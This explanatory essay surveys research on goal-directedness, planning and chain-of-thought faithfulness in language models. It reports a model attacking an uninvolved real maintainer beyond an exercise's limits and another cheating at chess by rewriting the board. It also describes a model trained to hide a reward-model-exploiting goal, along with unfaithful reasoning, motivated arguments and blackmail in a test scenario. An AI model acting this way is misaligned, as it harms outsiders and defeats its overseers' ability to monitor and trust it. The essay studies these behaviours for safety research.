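0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

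A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the first two terms become 0 and the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the mouse moves at random, assuming a goal doesn't help predict its moves, and the score is 0.

The score is best understood as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random, so it grows with the number of decisions. Ten independent choices like the mouse's, all correct, would score 6.9. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and a system scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is no more likely to do this by chance than to always run towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such cases a negative score.

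An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can search many candidates for the one that best predicts its behavior. But she has to restrict the search, because if a system always does the same thing in the same situation, the goal of doing exactly that will predict its behavior perfectly. For instance, it would be pointless to measure how strongly a language model aims to produce the text it produces.

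MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a small simulation where an agent had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the official goal fell, because more ways of behaving would reach it and success became weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, which fitted a narrower goal than the official one.

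A more serious limitation is that the measure can't distinguish a goal from a habit while conditions stay the same. A mouse that has calculated where to go and a mouse that follows the smell out of habit both score 0.69 if they always reach the cheese. Outcome devaluation would tell them apart, since only the habitual mouse would keep running to cheese that it knew would make it ill. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. They suggest that deliberately changing those conditions might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour, and that understanding a network's internal algorithm might do so even better.

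### Looking inside a language model agent

In early 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, and examined what was happening inside it (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls, and it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

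The agent chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. It always did so on grids without walls, but only about two thirds of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not just following a preference for one corner or direction.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. Each step was a means to the next, as when the lecturer went to the cupboard for the window key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected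 the key about two thirds of the time.

In most runs without a door, the agent left the key alone, as expected if it pursued the key only as a means. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining attraction to the key came from the model's training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the attraction was something like a habit that competed with the goal in the instructions but usually didn't override it.

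A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units with connections that are adjusted during training. The researchers used probes, small classifiers that predict something from the activity of these units. One probe was used to reconstruct the grid. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. It tended to spread the agent and the goal over several neighbouring squares, but its top prediction for either position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

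With such a map, researchers can ask whether a bad move was sensible given the agent's information. A person with an old map may walk into a closed road while still pursuing her goal sensibly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This is suggestive, but with only four possible moves, some of the matches will be coincidences. Overall, however, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, perhaps because the researchers had to reduce a blurred position to a single square.

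Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activity recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% from activity recorded afterwards, against 25% by guessing. The earlier activity was more informative for longer sequences. From it, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% by guessing. The network seems to encode a rough route before the reasoning, and mainly the next move afterwards.

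A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so these results don't prove that the maps and plans affect what the network does. To check, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The agent's choices changed only when they did this in all the network's layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They concluded that they had not established a causal link.

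### Editing a plan

The causal evidence is better for a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network, which learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how boxes move. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

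For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and also backwards from the targets, as Aristotle's man reasons back from the coat he needs. Some paths ran into an obstacle, and longer ones replaced them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns, the plans improved.

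The researchers then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added to the network's activity the pattern for "never step here" along the short route and the pattern for stepping onto the start of the long one. When they did this at the layer where it worked best, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases. A similar edit made it push a box along the long route in 80.6% of cases. Random patterns of about the same strength succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) works out much of the mechanism by which such a network builds its plan.

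This is more direct evidence that a means-end representation guides behaviour than any of the experiments on people provide, because nobody can edit a person's plan in this way. But the edits changed only the means, and the goal was still to get the boxes to the targets. The researchers did not test whether the agent would give up a target that had become worthless. It had no need to learn to do so, since the targets were always worth the same during its training. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, calls for research on the goal itself and proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores the goal and keeps it stable.

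Researchers have looked for planning on a very small scale in language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes a later word and also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Predicting the later word from the model's internal activity isn't enough, because a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but doesn't plan.

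One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model that writes "an" has apparently already chosen the noun. Of the five sizes of the Qwen-3 model whose internals they examined, only the largest chose "an" reliably. When they switched off the internal features that stood for "accountant", the model became less likely to write "an". When they made those features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed, "an" became more likely, even in two of the smaller models. Neither change had much effect where the right word was "a", which the models chose by default. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the models often had a rhyme ready but didn't shape the rest of the second line to suit it.

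Researchers still disagree about how much models plan their rhymes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in three families of models, and more clearly in larger models. But changing this information affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others still relied on the word they had to rhyme with. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in all 23 models it covers. Pushing a model's internal activity towards a particular noun changed both its answer and the article before it. This shows that a model can prepare for a word, but is weaker evidence that it normally does.

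Choosing "an" to fit "accountant" is about the shortest possible case of means-end reasoning, and a word the model is about to write isn't yet an end that it values. The results matter more for method, because researchers using a probe alone would have concluded that several models had plans they didn't use.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that observers cannot objectively determine a system's goals from either its behaviour or its internal activity. In their view, a score such as MEG measures only how well an observer's model fits the system, and an observer with a different model could get a different result.

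One objection to behavioural tests is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the other mice from getting it, and the run would look the same in each case. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The calculations needed to test for goals also soon become unmanageable when two mice respond to each other's choices.

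Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help establish whether it pursues a goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse searching for cheese might represent it only as something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

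The objection about detail also applies to people and rats, yet researchers have still learned about their goals. The devaluation tests with two foods, for example, showed that rats were working for a particular food and not just for food in general. Likewise, an experimenter can offer the mouse a different piece of cheese, a piece of bread or a yellow sponge. Each test rules out some descriptions of the goal, and those that remain differ only in situations that nobody has tried. No experiment will ever single out one description, but the mouse's goal isn't merely the observer's interpretation, because whether the mouse runs to the sponge doesn't depend on the observer.

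The empty grid is not much of a problem either. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, which need not mean a lack of goals. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the system wants cheese.

The experiment with the 1,000 networks is less damaging than it sounds, because it shows only that one probe may be unable to read the connection strengths of many separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues studied the activity of one network while it was playing and confirmed their findings by changing that activity, so they didn't need all networks to share a code. A network that sorts points into two groups is also a strange example of something with a goal, because it doesn't act on anything and no result of its sorting could lose its value.

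Rajcic and Søgaard do have a point about more complicated settings, because all the clear results come from grids, puzzles and single sentences, where the researchers knew in advance what the goal would be. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if people state their assumptions. For systems that interact with people and with one another, they recommend realistic simulations in which researchers observe how persistent and adaptable the behaviour is without first deciding what the goal is.

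### Scheming and the lesson of the apes

A loose standard for attributing goals does the most harm when the supposed goals are sinister. AI safety researchers use "scheming" for the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

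Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. Much of it relies on striking anecdotes and lacks control conditions. In one widely cited experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show only that models follow instructions, though the researchers presented it as a warning about models that hide their abilities. In another study, a model blackmailed an employee in a fictional company, but the researchers had written the story to close off other ways of reaching the goal.

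Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with the same structure but a harmless story. If a model given conflicting instructions about shutting itself down sometimes fails to shut down, researchers could give another model conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its behavior is just as inconsistent, the first model's inconsistency is no evidence that it wants to survive. They also object to describing models with words such as "pretending" and "willing", because a model can play many roles without having the characters' desires, just as an actor can play a convincing gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

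The critics don't deny that AI systems might scheme, and say they want better evidence because the risk could be serious. Their criticisms don't apply to every finding. They accept that one model, o3, did cheat at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games. Some later work meets their standards better. Mario Giulianelli, who co-wrote the critique, went on to lead the study of the grid-world agent, which compared grids containing a useless key with matching grids that had none.

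The comparison with an actor is useful, but an actor only pretends to do harm, whereas a model that controls a company's email can send the blackmail letter even if it is playing a part. If the model chose blackmail because that would achieve the goal in its instructions, and would have chosen something else had blackmail been useless, it was reasoning from an end to a means. The goal came from the story, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the model would pursue without the story.

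Researchers could test this by varying the story. They could make the blackmail pointless, for example by having the employee resign before the model acts, or they could cancel the goal but leave the opportunity for blackmail. A model that threatened him anyway would be following the script of a familiar kind of story. If it stopped in both cases, it would be responding to the goal and to whether blackmail would help achieve it. Many published studies rely instead on what the model wrote while working, although researchers disagree about how far such text reflects what the model computes.

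## What an AI model writes about its reasoning and what it computes

Researchers who want to know what goal a language model is pursuing often read its chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts. This text can look just like deliberation, with a goal, options and a decision, but it leaves out most of the computation the model does before writing each word.

### Two places to reason

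A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. It then adds the new token to the text and runs through the layers again. The model can therefore reason within a single pass, where nobody can read the reasoning directly, or over many passes, with the text carrying results from one to the next.

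A single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without written steps, and the steps produced large gains in mathematics, where each operation depends on the last.

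Researchers can test whether a model uses its own written reasoning by altering it. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), a model starts with four letters in four boxes and a list of 2 to 24 swaps, and writes out the new arrangement after each swap. The researchers replace one arrangement with a false one and let the model continue. The model is relying on the text if it continues from the false arrangement, but must have worked out the answer another way if it still gets it right. Larger models followed the written steps more. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also planted errors in the reasoning, reports that the text's importance depends on the difficulty of the task.

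The division between a model's text and its hidden computation partly resembles the one between conscious and non-conscious thought. Anything in the text is available to all the model's later reasoning, much as the contents of the global workspace are available throughout the brain, and the hidden computation can affect an answer without appearing in any report.

A model trained on human writing would produce sentences about thinking and wanting whether or not it felt anything, so those sentences are not evidence of experience. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard a model's written reasoning as an "externalized computational state", which need not be a report. Similarly, a woman who writes down 3,276 in the middle of a long multiplication is storing a number, not describing her mind. She may need her notes to finish, but they may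 tell a reader little about why she did the calculation.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke its activity down into "features", patterns that usually stand for something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The model had chained two steps without writing down the first, which people could not do with hidden digits.

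Sometimes a model writes out steps after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from their internal activity as they wrote. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the models once a probe was confident cut their output by up to 80% on those questions, with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions the reduction was at most 30%, which suggests that the models needed more of what they wrote. When the text changed course, the probes nearly always showed a large shift too, so even an unnecessary chain of thought partly reflects what the model is computing.

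*MicroLens* (2026) describes a case in which the answer was readable even earlier, in a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B. The researchers could read "Canberra" from the model's activity at the question mark, before it had written a word. Its written reasoning then went through "Australia" to reach the same answer.

A model may also settle on an action before it writes out its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that have to decide whether to use a tool. A simple probe of the models' internal activity could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the reasoning began. Pushing that activity towards the opposite decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision rather than opposing it, much as Freud's hypnotised patient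 found a reason for opening the umbrella. Where the push failed, the written reasoning may still have determined the decision.

How much a model can do without writing therefore matters to anyone who monitors its text. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), without letting them write any reasoning before they answered. It used 43 sets of tasks and graded each question's difficulty partly by how long people take to solve it. The results set a lower limit on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it to a reader, and the paper recommends that AI companies track them.

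### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues' best-known experiment comes closer to means-end reasoning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, which suggests that it did not leave the rhyme until the end.

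To test whether these features affected what the model wrote, Lindsey and colleagues changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. It also changed words in the middle of the line, such as "like", that had led up to "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect anywhere except at the line break.

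The model therefore represented the end of the line before it wrote the words leading there, and that representation helped select those words. When the researchers changed the represented ending, the words leading to it changed too. Aristotle's man who needs a coat also starts from the goal and reasons back to the steps.

The experiment doesn't show that the model valued the word "rabbit" for its own sake. The word was a means to a rhyme, and the rhyme was a means to the couplet the user had asked for. Two candidate words were active at once, but nothing indicates that the model weighed them against each other. The researchers also didn't make a planned word useless while leaving its features alone. They could have done this by adding an instruction, after the first line, that no line may end in an animal. A model that then switched to "habit" at once would be choosing the word for what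 it achieves. Finally, the knowledge that "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" might be only a learned pattern of English usage.

Researchers also don't know how often models plan this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Only one of the open models that Ma and Rui tested relied on the coming rhyme.

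### Whether the text mentions what influenced the answer

In a common test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

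Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, which reports those figures, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but answers usually summarize the reasoning and leave most of it out anyway.

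The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how cases are classified. When Young sorted the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also vary widely with the kind of hint. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Planted hints are artificial, but models also give misleading reasons without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and produced an argument for each. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed the prompt to find what actually influenced an answer. In many cases, the chain of thought gave no sign of an important part of the decision.

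A chain of thought can mislead through what it argues as well as what it leaves out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that departed from a source document they were supposed to follow. In 65.1% of its chains of thought, Claude Sonnet first argued that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o most often discussed the document without mentioning the departure. A reader would probably notice a model arguing against its source, but might mistake this for responsible behaviour.

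These results resemble Nisbett and Wilson's findings about people. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned position, and neither did the passers-by choosing stockings. In both cases, position may have influenced the choice without being a premise in any hidden reasoning.

In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the hidden process itself has a means-end structure. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate without a calculator, and multiply the result by 5. The user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had worked this out, but its internal computation had started from the suggested 4 and divided by 5 to find the intermediate value that would lead to that answer. When the researchers changed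 the suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to arrive at the new one. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it did the calculation it described and ignored false suggestions.

### Reports about internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In fact, one group of features had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had computed that it ended in 5. Lindsey and colleagues point out that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written but learn to do arithmetic by a separate process, so the explanation need not match the computation.

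Other reports depend on the state they describe. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strong just before the answer, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

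In another test, the researchers told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought in it. When they added the pattern for "lightning" while it read this, it reported lightning. With other concepts, it named the right one in most trials. However, the researchers seem to have supplied the opening of the reply, in which the model says it has detected a thought. If so, the test shows that the model could name the thought, but not that it would have noticed one unprompted.

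These patterns account for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the activity that represents a concept, but the model's reports depend heavily on them. Swapping this small part of one concept's activity for another's put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remaining activity did so in 5%. The patterns are also involved in silent reasoning. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in its activity, followed by "seven", though it wrote neither. When the patterns were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

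A model can report some of what it computes without writing it down, but not all of it. It can correctly continue a story in the past tense without the pattern for "past" appearing, but the pattern appears when the model is asked about tense. *J-Space*, an article explaining the research, describes two ways a model can use the fact that a text is in Spanish. One lets it process the language, and the other lets it name the language and reason about it. The distinction between what a model can and can't report is much closer to the human division between access and automatic processing than the distinction between written and unwritten reasoning is.

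In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache refer to "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace. But within a pass, information moves only forward through the model's layers, without the loops that carry signals back and forth in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and the article describes it as premature to call the second route conscious.

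### A judgement that did not guide the action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. The model also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

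The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might have misunderstood the situation. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case with simulated tools. They took a summary of the model's work up to the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They gave the model this summary and either let it continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

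With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

In a comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

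The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so this isn't quite like a person who judges an action wrong and does it anyway. Depending on the model, the reasoning text mentioned possible real harm in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. In the others, the model may never have made the judgement it would have given if asked. The lecturer is similar if he opens the window without thinking of the microphone, but he would probably stop if somebody reminded him of it, whereas Mythos 5 had the relevant facts available and carried on.

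When asked whether the maintainer was real, the models also gave bad arguments that he was not. For instance, Mythos 5 often cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, though many real programmers use them too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect. They did not trace the reasoning inside the model, which Lindsey and colleagues did for the cosine.

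The prohibition stopped most of the attacks, so the model was not just following a fixed routine. Facts about harm did not have this effect. We would expect this from a system that pursued the exercise's goal and gave little weight to harming outsiders unless an instruction prohibited it. A further test would be to give the model the data it was looking for and see whether the attack stopped.

### What a denial or an avowal is worth

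Training can cause a model to deny having a goal. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had given the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal the goal when asked. Features connected with the biases were still active in all 100 short conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tried. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features, the chance that the model would write such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

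A model's denial that it has a goal is weak evidence that it lacks one, especially if its developers trained it to give that answer. The absence of a goal from its chain of thought is stronger evidence when the task is too long for the model to do without writing. If a plan takes 20 dependent steps and the model can do only two or three internally, some trace of the plan should appear in the text. The absence of a trace is very weak evidence when the model can make the choice in a single pass.

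A model's claim to want something is not proof either, because the model may make that claim when the prompt or a familiar kind of story calls for it. A goal that appears in the model's written reasoning before it acts deserves more attention, particularly if the action changes when researchers edit that reasoning. Even then, the model might have written the reasoning to justify a choice it had already made. Researchers can check this by looking for the choice in the model's internal activity from before it wrote the reasoning.

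A model's statement of its goal is most useful for suggesting what to test. If a model writes that it needs a file to finish a report, an experimenter can cancel the report and see whether the model still tries to get the file. The result is much better evidence than the model's statement. The same test works on a model that denies wanting the file, as long as someone suspects that it does.
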